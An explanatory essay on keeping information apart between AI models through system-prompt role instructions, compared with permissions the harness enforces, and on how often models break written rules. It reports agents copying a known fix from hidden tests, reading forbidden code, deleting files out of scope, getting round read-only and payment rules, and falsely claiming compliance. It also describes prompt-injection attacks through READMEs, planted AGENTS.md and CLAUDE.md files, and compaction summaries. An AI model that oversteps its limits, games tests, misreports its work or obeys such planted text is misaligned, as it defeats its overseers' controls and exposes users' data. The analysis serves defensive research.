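# Role Instructions in System Prompts as a Way of Keeping Information Apart Between AI Models

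## Why people keep information from one model and not another

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. People often run several models, or several sessions of one model, on the same job, so that one drafts and another checks, or one solves a problem and another marks the answer. Many of these arrangements work only if one model has not seen something that another has. The easiest way to arrange this is with a sentence of plain English. Whoever deploys a model can place text, called the system prompt, before the conversation to tell the model how to behave. The role instruction is the part that gives the model its job and states what it may read or do, such as "Read only the submission folder." Some coding tools load it from an instruction file in the project instead. How well a role instruction works depends on the purpose of the separation and on how text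 reaches the model.

### Arrangements that depend on separation

When one model writes and another reviews, hiding the writer's reasoning should let the reviewer judge the work without being influenced by the writer's explanations. *CoWriter* (2026), a system in which several models help a person write, gives its reviewer the current document and the writing goal but withholds the chat history and the activity log. *Sequential subagents*, a set of programming course slides from UT Austin, describes a similar setup in which the reviewer starts from the list of code changes and never sees the builder's account of them.

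The measured benefit of a fresh session is modest. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation script, then asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find them. A fresh session with only the finished piece scored 28.6% on F1, a measure that combines the share of reported errors that were real with the share of real errors that the reviewer caught. A second review inside the original session scored 21.7%. That gap held when Song averaged three runs, although the two conditions also differed in the language of the review. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which is too close to 28.6% to show whether a fresh session does better. The first version of the paper had reported a clear lead for the fresh session in this comparison too, but Song withdrew that claim after failing to verify the records of one run and finding that the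 lead came from a different run.

Long before AI, software companies separated specification writers from programmers in a practice called clean-room development. *Clean room coding in the age of AI*, by the law firm Reed Smith, explains that one team studies an existing program and writes down what it does, and a second team that has never seen the original code writes a new program from that description. If someone later alleges copying, the separation is evidence that the second team created its program independently. Reed Smith leaves open whether AI agents could make up both teams if instructions kept one of them away from the original code.

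Dan Blanchard tried something close to this in February 2026. Blanchard maintains chardet, a Python library that detects a text file's character encoding, and wanted to drop the old code's restrictive licence. Blanchard wrote the requirements, and Anthropic's model Claude wrote the new program, starting from an empty repository and under explicit instructions not to look at the old code.

Testers keep the answer key from the model being tested so that its score reflects its ability. *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a benchmark for agents (models that act through software tools), therefore gives only the evaluator access to gold answers, scoring scripts and checklists. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a task from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, in which the agent could read both the correct fix and the hidden tests. The agent ran the hidden tests, compared its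 files with the correct ones until they matched byte for byte, and submitted the known fix. Passing this way is no evidence that the agent can diagnose a fault. SplitBench, the system in *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), avoids this problem by keeping the expected answers out of both the environment where the agent works and the one where its work runs.

Finally, two models may repeat the same analysis so that their agreement counts as evidence. That agreement is weak evidence if one model has read the other's result. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) runs research agents in parallel with a shared message board. While an agent works in isolation mode, it can post to the board but cannot read it. Once its task closes, it reads the other agents' posts and gives a verdict on each candidate answer. The separation has to last only until each agent has reached its own candidates.

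### How a file's content reaches a model

A model can read a file only when the file's text is in its context window, the text it works from when it produces output. It can also draw on what it learned in training. Claude's training data included the old chardet code, and Blanchard found that Claude could describe the library's design from memory, with mistakes. A model is far more likely to copy source text word for word when that text is in its context window.

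The context window fills through the harness, the program that runs a model, assembles its context and carries out its tool calls. In the terms of Anthropic's *Glossary*, Claude Code is a harness and Claude is the model it runs. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the sequence for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool:

1. The harness assembles a list of items: instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note of the current folder, the user's message. OpenAI's server turns the list into a single prompt.
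2. The model produces output from that prompt. The output is either an answer for the user or a tool call, meaning a request that the harness do something, such as open a file.
3. The harness carries out the request.
4. The harness adds the result to the list and sends the longer list back to the model.

The loop runs until the model produces an answer. In Bolin's example, a user asks the model to add a diagram to a project's README file. The model requests a command that prints the file, and the harness runs it and adds the file's text below the instructions. Later requests include that text with the rest of the conversation, unless the conversation grows so long that the harness replaces the conversation so far with a condensed version.

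At step 1, a role instruction enters the context as text alongside other text. Each item has a role, and OpenAI ranks the roles in the order system, developer, user, assistant, but only to indicate how much weight their content should have. At step 2, the model generates a continuation of everything in its context, with no table of permissions to check a request against. A good role instruction makes the model less likely to generate a forbidden request. Step 3 is the first point at which a request can be refused, because the harness is ordinary software and can compare the request with a rule before acting on it.

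Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, give this a formal shape. They write the trusted instructions as I and the untrusted material, such as retrieved documents and tool results, as O. The model receives concat(I, O), a single sequence. Warnings and dividing marks only lengthen the sequence. Nothing in the model's arithmetic forces the influence of one part on the other to zero. They then split the probability R of a violation, for instance the disclosure of a secret, into two terms:

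R = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Here q is the probability that the model can still see the forbidden item after a defence is applied, a is the chance of a violation when the item is visible, and b is the chance when it is not. A defence made only of prompt text leaves the item visible, so q = 1 and the risk R = a, which depends entirely on the model's behaviour and can only be found by measurement. Removing the item beforehand makes q = 0 and leaves a risk of b, the chance that the model produces the item unaided. In the experiments of Alpay and Alpay, the forbidden text is already in the context. A model told to leave a file alone would have to make a tool call to read it, which may well lower the risk, but the risk still depends on the model's behaviour.

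### Soft and hard separation

Soft separation works only while the model, or the person using it, follows an instruction. With hard separation, something outside the model enforces the limit, so the withheld material cannot enter the model's context, whatever the model does.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code makes the same distinction: "Permission rules are enforced by Claude Code, not by the model." Instructions in a prompt or project file affect what Claude attempts but don't change what Claude Code allows. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* classes project instruction files as context, not enforced configuration. UT Austin slides on agent permissions describe limits on file and network access that the operating system enforces, so they hold even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing.

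A setting produces hard separation only if every route to the material is shut. Codex has a sandbox that limits what commands can touch, and Bolin notes that Codex places a message describing the sandbox in the context. The sandbox covers only the command tool that Codex provides, so tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to supply their own limits. Anthropic likewise warns that a rule against one command does not stop the model from invoking the same program in another form.

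### A running example

Suppose that model A writes an analysis of a data set and model B reviews it. The project has one folder for A's finished submission, one for A's working notes, and one for an answer key, which the person in charge will later use to score both the analysis and the review. B's system prompt contains the role instruction "read only the submission folder", but B has an unrestricted file tool.

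| Folder | May A see it? | May B see it? | Can B's file tool open it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A's notes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Answer key | No | No | Yes |

For the notes and the key, the last two columns differ, and only the role instruction keeps B from reading them. This soft separation can fail even if B isn't hostile. An undefined abbreviation in the submission could prompt B to search the whole project, and the search might turn up A's notes, with A's reasons for every doubtful choice. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, advises customers to assume that an agent can do anything within the access it has been granted. On that assumption, the last column accurately describes what B may see.

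The person in charge could enforce the separation by giving B a copy of the submission in an environment where its tools can reach nothing else. This takes some setup, and people disagree about whether it is worth the effort.

### Is the instruction enough?

One view is that a clear instruction to a capable model is enough for ordinary work, because nobody is attacking the system, the model can finish its job without the forbidden folder, and a stray read spoils only one review. Everyday practice tends to follow this view. The delegation template in UT Austin's *Sequential subagents* has a field for boundaries, and one of its sample entries is a role instruction not to search the entire home directory. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* suggests a centrally managed instruction file for standards that must apply across an organisation, including security policies and compliance requirements.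 Anthropic also reports that Claude follows specific and concise instructions more consistently than vague ones. But it supports the view only in part, since it points users to permission settings for blocking a file path.

Blanchard's rewrite of chardet illustrates this view. On the first day, a subagent, a helper session that Claude starts for part of a task, tried to look through the old repository despite the instruction. The harness's permission check stopped it, because Blanchard refused the request. Two days later, subagents checking how some old options behaved used a different tool to fetch a file of about 567 lines from the old code, and the whole file entered the context. Blanchard hadn't asked for this and "didn't expect it to happen". The damage was limited because the core of the new program was already finished. On other occasions Blanchard sent Claude to old files, mostly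 ones Blanchard had written, so both the person and the model loosened the rule. One project can't show how often such lapses occur, but this one shows that they can happen without an attacker.

The opposing view is that permissions should be enforced outside the prompt. In January 2026 the US standards agency NIST asked how to secure AI agents, and *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* summarises AWS's reply. The company's most important architectural principle is that fixed controls outside the model should govern which tools an agent can use and which data it can reach. A model can be told to respect access boundaries, AWS writes, but "it has no reliable mechanism to enforce them". AWS expects that specialised AI agents may one day take over some of this control, but still from outside the agent being controlled.

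Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, turned the principle into working guidance, which AWS's *Agentic security* presents as a chapter in a 2026 eBook. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, Rittenhouse and Johnson want a company to apply a user's existing permissions at retrieval and filter the results before they reach the context window. They also want the layer that handles tool calls to refuse them by default. "The model is never the control," they write. For B, this would mean a file tool that opens only the submission folder.

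AWS sells products that do this kind of enforcement. Its guidance is written for company data and deliberate attackers, but one of its reasons also applies to a reviewer and a folder of notes. Even without an attacker, the same prompt can produce a compliant response on one request and a violation on the next. How much this matters depends on how often it happens and how much harm a single violation does. If B reads A's notes, the review is worth less, but if B opens the answer key even once, its score as a reviewer is invalid.

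## How often models keep to a written restriction

In 2026 several research groups measured breach rates, the share of runs in which a model breaks a written rule. The most useful experiments keep the task the same and change only whether the rule is present or where it appears. With a rule in place, breach rates range from zero to about 90%, depending on the model, the task and the rule's position. None of these experiments tested a reviewer with a role instruction to stay out of a folder, so the relevance of each depends on how closely it resembles that case.

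### With and without a rule

In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) tested rules about which tools a model may use. Uppala assembled descriptions of 507 tools from business services and wrote 200 tasks in which the best-fitting tool lay outside the model's role. For example, an analytics assistant might receive a request that called for a payment tool. Fifty tasks named the forbidden operation, fifty only implied it, fifty claimed special authority, and fifty led up to it with a harmless first step. Uppala ran every task under three conditions. In the first, the model saw all the tools and no rule. In the second, it also saw a system prompt that listed the permitted tools by name and forbade the rest. In the third, a program removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model received it. The table gives the share of tasks in which the model picked a forbidden tool.

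| Model | No rule | Written list of permitted tools | Forbidden tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The written list helped all three models, two of them a great deal. The zeros in the last column are there because the design left the model no forbidden tool to pick. Withholding files has a similar effect. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) reports that hiding the test files from coding agents brought cheating on the tests close to zero, though it also lowered the agents' scores on ordinary tasks.

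The figures for the written list probably overstate how often current models would break the restriction. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B are small open-weight models from 2024, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is the small model in Anthropic's 2025 range. Uppala also forced the models to call a tool on every task, so a model that would otherwise have refused or asked a question could obey only by calling a permitted tool that did not do the job.

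Uppala ran a second test, with different requests, in which the models could decline. For 100 of these requests, no permitted tool would work. With the written list in its prompt, Haiku made no tool call on 99 of them, so it can have broken the rule at most once. Qwen made no call on 35, and Llama, which had the lowest breach rate in the first test, did so on only 13. Many of Llama's calls may have gone to permitted but useless tools, since it still made a call on 71 of the 100 requests when the forbidden tools were removed. Haiku may simply have been reluctant to call tools at all, since it handled only 19.3% of the ordinary, permitted requests exactly as intended. Still, the second test makes it doubtful that Haiku would break the rule 11.5% of the time if it were free to decline.

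Models also overstep when nobody is trying to mislead them. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless requests and counted the runs in which an agent did something outside the scope of the request. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder, and an overeager agent also deletes the only copy of some production credentials. For 76 scenarios, they wrote two versions of the prompt that differed only in whether they included a block headed "Scope of consent", which stated what the agent was free to do. Removing the block raised the rate of out-of-scope runs from 0% to 17.1% for Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 21.1% for MiniMax-M2.7, and from 3.9% to 15.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

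A few lines of text appear to have prevented most of the damage, but the effect was smaller in a larger test. Qu and colleagues built a set of 500 scenarios that also varied the prompt's style, the folder's contents and the number of distractions. In this set, GLM-4.6 went out of scope in 14.4% of runs with no stated boundary. An explicit boundary lowered that by only 2.6 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Qu and colleagues regard the result from the 76 scenarios as an upper bound because they picked those scenarios by hand. That result also varied with the random seed. Without the block, MiniMax's rate was 21.1% with one seed and 6.6% with another. In the larger set, the harness mattered far more than the stated boundary. Sonnet 4.6 went out of scope in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but in 1.1% in OpenHands, a harness that asks before continuing.

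*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) provides the best evidence for written rules. Lim and Neo took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one off partway, and had a second model continue it by playing the user and making up tool results. The model under test had to edit a file, but the edit failed because the file was read-only. With no written policy, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro each tried to get around the protection in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. When the sessions were repeated with a project instruction that forbade editing read-only files or changing their permissions, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never tried to get around the protection, while Kimi K3 still tried in 13 sessions.

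Part of this large drop comes from the rule clearing up an ambiguity, since a model without a policy could take the read-only error for a fault that needed repair. Model B, the reviewer in the running example, is in a similar position, because nothing about a folder of notes shows that a reviewer should leave it alone. A role instruction gives B information it could not get otherwise, and two of these three recent models acted on such information every time. However, the test was short, with at most three exchanges per session, and the tool results were invented. Zero breaches in 100 runs is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence.

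### Where the rule stands

A rule can appear in the system prompt, in the user's request, or in a document that the model opens while working. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) compared the last two, using 12 open-weight models and 13,968 runs. Each of its 97 scenarios gives an agent an everyday task in an invented organisation and a rule that prevents the agent from finishing it. In one scenario, a grant payment needs two signatures and has only one, so the agent should stop and report that the payment is still waiting. Each scenario has one version in which the user states the rule and another in which the rule appears only in an internal document that the task points to.

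Lee and colleagues also varied how hard the harness pushed the agent to finish. In persistent runs, the prompt told the agent to keep going until the task was done, and the harness sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. The table shows breach rates for four of the models and the average of all 12.

| Model | User states rule | User states rule, persistent run | Rule in document | Rule in document, persistent run |
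|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.5% | 1.5% | 5.7% | 14.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 17.0% | 23.2% | 64.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12.9% | 15.5% | 64.9% | 89.7% |
| Average of 12 models | 4.7% | 8.5% | 32.2% | 43.6% |

In persistent runs, models on average broke a rule five times as often when it came from a document as when it came from the user, but that average doesn't describe any actual model. Without persistence, six of the models broke document rules in 50 to 66% of runs, and the other six in 0.5 to 6.2%. A model's own rate is therefore more useful than the average for choosing a reviewer. Lee and colleagues used a single harness and tested no closed models, so their table has no rates for the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

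The figures for user-stated rules are probably the closer match for model B, because B is given its role instruction directly, before the work starts. However, Lee and colleagues did not test rules in the system prompt itself. Their results are evidence against a system prompt that only tells B to follow the project handbook and leaves the reading restriction in the handbook.

A model may also never open the document that contains the restriction. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, gave four coding agents tasks from open-source projects that have rules about AI-written contributions. When the rule was in a file that the harness did not load automatically, the agents opened that file in only 12 of 347 runs. Quoting the rule in an instruction file that the harness did load raised three of the four agents' compliance with rules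 on disclosing AI use from 17–40% to 60–77%.

Quoting the rule had almost no effect when the project banned AI contributions altogether. Three agents never declined the work, and the fourth, Codex running GPT-5.5, declined in 3 of 30 runs. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents can learn to take an extra step but rarely hold back. This result is worrying for B's role instruction, which also requires B to hold back. But B can still write a complete review without opening A's notes, while a ban on AI contributions rules out the entire task.

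Evidence from everyday projects is mixed too. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, collected project instruction files from 268 software repositories and wrote scripts to check whether agents' code changes followed them. They could check 2,053 instructions. On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the changes to which it applied, but they followed 54.4% of the instructions every time and 37.3% of them never.

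These percentages are rough. Half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant changes to check, and when Voria and colleagues inspected a sample of their scripts by hand, they found that only 71.3% tested the instruction correctly. The method also works only for instructions whose effects are visible in the finished files. It could not detect a breach of "do not open the notes folder", because reading a file does not change it.

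Telling agents the rules also had a modest effect in a benchmark of repository policies. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) reports that about 23 policies applied to a typical run. Agents broke an average of 7.7 of them when the prompt left the policies out and 6.6 when it included them.

### Why models break rules they have read

The simplest explanation is that following the rule can get in the way of finishing the task. Lee and colleagues have the most direct evidence, because they varied only the pressure to finish. This pressure raised the breach rate in 21 of 24 combinations of model and rule position. In a control version, the harness gave the agent another turn without telling it to continue, which made no significant difference in 23 of the 24 combinations. The pressure to finish therefore seems to matter more than the additional turn. Half of the extra breaches happened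 before the harness first sent the agent back, so a line in the opening prompt about finishing the job can be enough to cause a breach.

Lee and colleagues also had a model read a sample of the transcripts. In 83% of the breaches in persistent runs, the agent gave the user's goal as a reason for overriding the rule. A model's stated reasons are not always what caused its behaviour, but here they are consistent with the experiment's results.

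Models sometimes follow a written rule when they should not. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents a one-page rules file. One rule called for a safeguard against duplicate requests, and another told the agent to do exactly what the task asked. The two rules conflicted on the tasks Dhuri set. Three agents followed the task, but Codex added the safeguard, and its score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. A reviewer could make the same kind of mistake by refusing to open a data file that it needs and is allowed to read.

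Few of the breaches in Unfinished-Bench happened because the agent overlooked the rule. When agents in persistent runs broke a rule from a document, a tool had returned the rule's text before the agent began to act in 98.3% of cases. In 87 of a sample of 98 such breaches, the agent had written the rule down in its own reasoning. In the grant payment scenario, Gemma 4 12B stopped twice because of the missing signature. After the harness sent it back a second time, it noted that an emergency payment option was meant for a different situation, then used that option to release the money. When the user had stated the rule, the same model kept to it through all six reminders.

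In one of Lim and Neo's sessions, Kimi K3 similarly described the policy as a hard constraint and then wrote that it needed to work around it. Repeating a rule or putting it in capitals is unlikely to help much in such cases, since the model has already noticed the rule. In *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), a set of security-testing tasks with written limits on what the agent may touch, the breach rate did not differ significantly between limits given as a casual message and limits given as a formal list.

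Agents do not reliably report their own breaches. In the sample Lee and colleagues examined, Gemma 4 26B falsely reported that it had complied after 12 of its 20 breaches, while Qwen 3.8 27B did so after none of its 10.

In long sessions, the rule may also disappear when the harness condenses the conversation, a step called compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that summaries of real coding sessions lost instructions such as "don't touch X" far more often than descriptions of what to build. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was explicitly told to keep safety rules when it summarised, but only 53% of the rules survived the first round and 10% survived five rounds.

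*The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes tests in which agents never crossed a boundary while the written limits remained in the context, but did so in 87% of runs after a summary left the limits out. Models may also follow a rule less well as a conversation grows longer, even if nothing has been summarised. *Governance Decay* (2026) cites work by Gamage that found this for prohibitions. Summarising can't delete a role instruction if the harness resends the full system prompt with every request, but it can delete a restriction that someone typed into the chat halfway through.

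### Training models to rank instructions

Developers are trying to make models more reliable by training them to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by source and places text from tools below the user's messages. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes training data that OpenAI built for this purpose. The examples contain conflicting instructions, and the model earns a reward for following the higher-ranked one. Training GPT-5-Mini on this data raised its average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy from 84.1% to 94.1% and cut unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7%.

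That is progress, though roughly one test case in 17 still went wrong. Performance also depends on how complicated the ranking of authority is. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that GPT-5 scored above 99% in OpenAI's own tests with two levels of authority. On a new test with many levels, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of 13 models, at only 42.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored 39.4%.

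This training should help B most when other text contradicts the role instruction, as when a user argues for an exception or a file contains planted instructions. It may help less when B runs into an undefined abbreviation and looks for its meaning, because B's reason to look then comes from its own task rather than from a lower-ranked instruction that conflicts with the rule.

The training could even make models more likely to break rules in documents. In Unfinished-Bench, the user wants the task finished, but an office document forbids it. A model that applied the ranking mechanically would follow the user's request and break the rule.

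### From test tasks to ordinary work

Most of these breach rates come from tasks designed to tempt the model. In ScopeBench, Caldwell and colleagues made it impossible to reach the goal without breaking the rule. They estimate that agents broke it in 13 to 66% of runs across eight models, and describe these figures as an upper bound for tasks where the agent could also reach the goal by permitted means. Uppala's tasks and those of Lee and colleagues contain a similar conflict between goal and rule. B's usual task does not, because the submission folder should hold everything that a review requires.

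B's overall breach rate depends on how often A's notes would be useful to it. Suppose that they would be useful in 5% of reviews, and that B opens them in 11.5% of those cases, which was Haiku's breach rate in Uppala's first test. If B never opens the notes otherwise, its overall breach rate is 0.05 × 0.115, or about 0.6%. The 5% is invented, and the real figure would depend on how complete the submissions are. A person could lower it by making sure that each submission defines its terms and includes its data.

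The rate for ordinary work may still be well above zero. Dhuri tested three agents on small programming jobs where they ran into limits such as a blocked service or a destructive shortcut. In 90 steps where a separate program guarded the limit, the agents tried to cross it five times, three without the rules file and two with it. All five attempts came from the same agent, OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. These numbers are far too small to show whether the file helped, but they suggest that attempts are uncommon in this kind of work, even for agents running without their usual permission prompts.

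Results from test tasks can also understate the risk. Uppala counted one tool choice per task, but a reviewer may make dozens of tool calls in a session, and each call is another chance to open the wrong file. A harness that pushes B to be thorough adds the kind of pressure that raised breach rates in Unfinished-Bench.

### Breaches over many runs

A low breach rate per run can still add up. If each run has a probability p of a breach, and the runs are independent, the probability of at least one breach in n runs is

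1 − (1 − p)^n

At the 4% rate that Llama 3.1 8B scored with a written list, the chance of at least one occurrence in 50 runs is 1 − 0.96^50, or about 87%. The table shows the same calculation for other rates.

| Breach rate per run | At least one breach in 10 runs | At least one breach in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% |
| 4% | 33.5% | 87.0% |
| 13% | 75.2% | 99.9% |

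Real runs are not fully independent. A model that opens the notes because of one confusing submission will probably open them again if it reviews that submission again. In the extreme case, 4% of submissions would always cause a breach and the rest never would. Fifty reviews of one randomly chosen submission would then have only a 4% chance of including any breach, but if one review had a breach, all 50 would. Fifty reviews of different submissions are closer to the independent case. In both cases, the expected number of breaches is 50 × 0.04, or two.

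A single breach can also spoil later runs. If B opens an answer key that covers all 50 submissions, its scores on the later ones may be worthless too, provided B works in one continuous session or can save what it found.

The calculation also shows how hard it is to prove by testing that a role instruction is good enough. Keeping the risk of any breach over 50 independent runs below 5% requires a breach rate of about 0.1% or lower per run. A trial of 100 runs without a breach cannot establish that, since a true rate of 3% would produce this result about one time in 20. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a breach, using the same model, harness and kind of task.

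## Jailbreaks and planted instructions

Most of the breaches described so far happened because a rule interfered with a task. A role instruction also has to work when the model reads text that contradicts it, whether from the user, a file or web page, or another model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines a jailbreak as users working against the intent of the model's designer, and prompt injection as an outsider turning the system against the intent of its user. A message from another model may be neither, because its sender may mean no harm and the harness may pass it on as if a user had typed it.

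### A user who argues for an exception

A user might tell model B, the reviewer, that the person in charge has approved access to A's notes. B should comply if this is true, but it cannot check, and the text it receives is the same either way. A user can also present the notes as part of any thorough review, or start with a harmless request and move towards the notes in small steps.

Persuasion over several messages is hard for models to resist. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, attacked 15 closed models from five companies. According to Cisco, their employer, single-message attacks succeeded in 2.19% to 64.91% of tests, depending on the model, and multi-turn attacks succeeded in 7.89% to 88.30%. The models ranked differently on the two tests, so a good score on single-message attacks doesn't show that a model will resist multi-turn attacks.

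Attackers also succeed more often when they can revise their prompts. *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports automated attacks on two Anthropic models, using 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises had almost stopped working, but a search that kept rewording its prompts based on the model's answers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of the requests.

Both studies concern harmful content. In a public contest on Gray Swan Arena, a platform for testing AI security, attackers instead tried to break deployment policies, which are closer to role instructions. Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, reports that the attackers got all 50 agents to violate policies. They produced 60,000 violations, about one for every 25 chats.

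The evidence on how recent models respond to claimed authority is mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it cannot verify, but less likely than earlier models to ignore an explicit constraint. This could mean that B follows the rule well until somebody claims the right to lift it.

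Many reviewers are run by a script and get no user messages after they start, so no user can persuade them to ignore their role instructions. But B still has to read files, which may contain planted instructions.

### Instructions planted in files

Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, collected 500 README files, the introductory documents of software projects, from repositories in five programming languages. Into each file they inserted a step, disguised as part of the installation, that would send private data to an outside server. They then had an agent set up the projects, and counted an attack as successful only if the private file left the machine. The success rate reached 85% and varied little with the step's position in the file. The agent also followed links, and Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* gives a rate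 of about 91% for steps placed two links away from the README.

The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, an old model, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a current model would comply. In a separate simulation, four other old models called a function that would have leaked data in 46% to 79% of runs. Human readers did no better at noticing the planted steps. Kao and colleagues gave 15 people three READMEs each, and nobody identified the planted step as suspicious, although their task was to improve the documents' clarity, not to look for attacks.

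Other planted instructions are in project files that agents load automatically, such as AGENTS.md for Codex and CLAUDE.md for Claude Code. In October 2026 the company Forever Security described an AGENTS.md found on a customer's computer, disguised as engineering guidelines and aimed at Codex. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* reports that when Forever's researchers tested the file, Codex ran the attacker's software in more than 90% of attempts, though most attempts used a harmless stand-in for that software. The researchers then wrote a CLAUDE.md with instructions to route Claude Code's traffic through a server they controlled, and Claude Code complied about half the time. The article doesn't give the number of attempts or name the models.

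This route matters for B if B starts work inside the submission folder. Anyone who can write to that folder could leave an instruction file there, and the harness might load it alongside B's role instruction. Training B to distrust text from tools would then help little, because the planted text would arrive as part of B's own instructions.

The file doesn't have to come from a person with access, either. NVIDIA demonstrated a compromised code library that writes an AGENTS.md file when it detects Codex. OpenAI replied that this adds little to the risk a compromised library already poses. That is a fair answer about security in general, but a planted file can reduce a reviewer's independence even if it does no other damage.

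Planted text is still rare in repositories. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a scan of two million READMEs, of which 5.1% contained text hidden from human readers. A classifier flagged hidden text that could steer an AI agent in 1,864 repositories, or roughly one per thousand files scanned. That count overstates deliberate planting because it includes any hidden text that could steer an agent, whatever its author intended. B is therefore more likely to encounter planted text in a submission from someone who gains by it than in a file picked at random.

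### A submission that sends B to the notes

A's submission is the one document that B must read closely, and it might include an instruction for the reviewer to consult A's working notes. A may have written this innocently, as a human analyst would refer a colleague to the details. Either way, the instruction conflicts with B's role instruction, which forbids reading the notes. It also gives B both a reason to read them and their location, whereas an undefined abbreviation would have given B only a reason to search.

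B should leave the notes closed and report that the submission depends on material outside it. Training on instruction priority encourages this response. But careful reviewers normally follow up cited sources, so B's role as a reviewer encourages it to open the notes.

Attacks using this general kind of text have worked on reviewing agents. The AI Now Institute built a working attack on Claude Code and Codex acting as security reviewers, with models as recent as Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. According to The Hacker News (2026), the agent in such an attack reads an ordinary README, mistakes a script for part of its task and runs it without an approval prompt appearing. A malicious configuration file would usually have triggered a warning about trusting the folder.

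*Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) calls an injection covert if it succeeds and leaves no visible trace in the agent's final response. Whether an injection is covert depends on whether the agent returns to the user's task afterwards. If B reads the notes and then writes a normal review, the person in charge cannot tell from the review that B read them.

### A message taken as an order

When several models work together, one model's output often becomes another's input, as a handover note, a summary or a list of tasks. If the harness delivers model A's message to model B in the user's turn, B has good reason to treat it as the user's request. B would then give more weight to a remark by A that the notes should also be checked than to the same remark in a submission.

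*Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) provides the nearest measurement. It studies compaction, in which one model call summarizes a long session and the next uses the summary as its memory. Some harnesses first turn the conversation into plain text with labels for who said what. Text from a file can then pass for something the user typed, and the summary records it as the user's instruction. Dabirsiaghi ran each harness 15 times. In five harnesses that work this way, planted approvals entered the summary as the user's in 87% to 100% of runs. This never happened in four harnesses that store the speaker in a separate field.

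Dabirsiaghi also tested whether the next agent would obey the planted text, which this time put a folder off-limits. A fresh agent received the summary and a task that required editing a file in that folder, and Dabirsiaghi checked whether its plan avoided the file.

| Origin of the restriction | Plans that avoided the file |
|---|---|
| The user stated it | 98% |
| Planted in a tool result | 92% |
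| No restriction | 6% |

Each row has 48 runs, so the gap between 98% and 92% is about three runs and could easily be chance. The agents produced plans and did not carry them out, but they clearly treated the planted rule as real. In the running example, a line like this could keep B away from the part of the submission that contains an error.

Planted permission is the greater danger to A's notes, and in a smaller test it worked about as well as genuine permission. With either kind, agents ran a command they should have questioned in five of five short sessions and two of five long ones. Without permission, they never ran it. In these tests, a fresh agent received the summary. In a live test, where the same agent had inspected the suspicious material before the harness condensed the session, the attack worked about half the time.

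A warning in the prompt helped only partly. Dabirsiaghi took a rule against injected instructions from Gemini CLI, Google's coding tool, and applied it to conversations in the vulnerable plain-text form. The share of planted approvals that passed as the user's fell from 83% to 62% with an OpenAI model and from 86% to 60% with one from Zhipu, but only from 53% to 46% with one from Anthropic. A program that compared the summary with what the user had typed caught 77% of such approvals. It could do this because the harness, unlike the summarising model, still had the original record of who said what.

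### Telling an instruction from data

Even with correct labels, it is hard for a model to tell commands from data. Conventional programs separate the two by fixed rules, but Alpay and Alpay point out that an agent often has only the prose in its prompt to mark the division.

The same wording can be either information or an instruction. For example, "The figure can be checked in the notes" is information to someone summarising the submission, but a task to someone working through it. To tell which applies, B needs information about who wrote the line, what authority that person has and what the user wanted.

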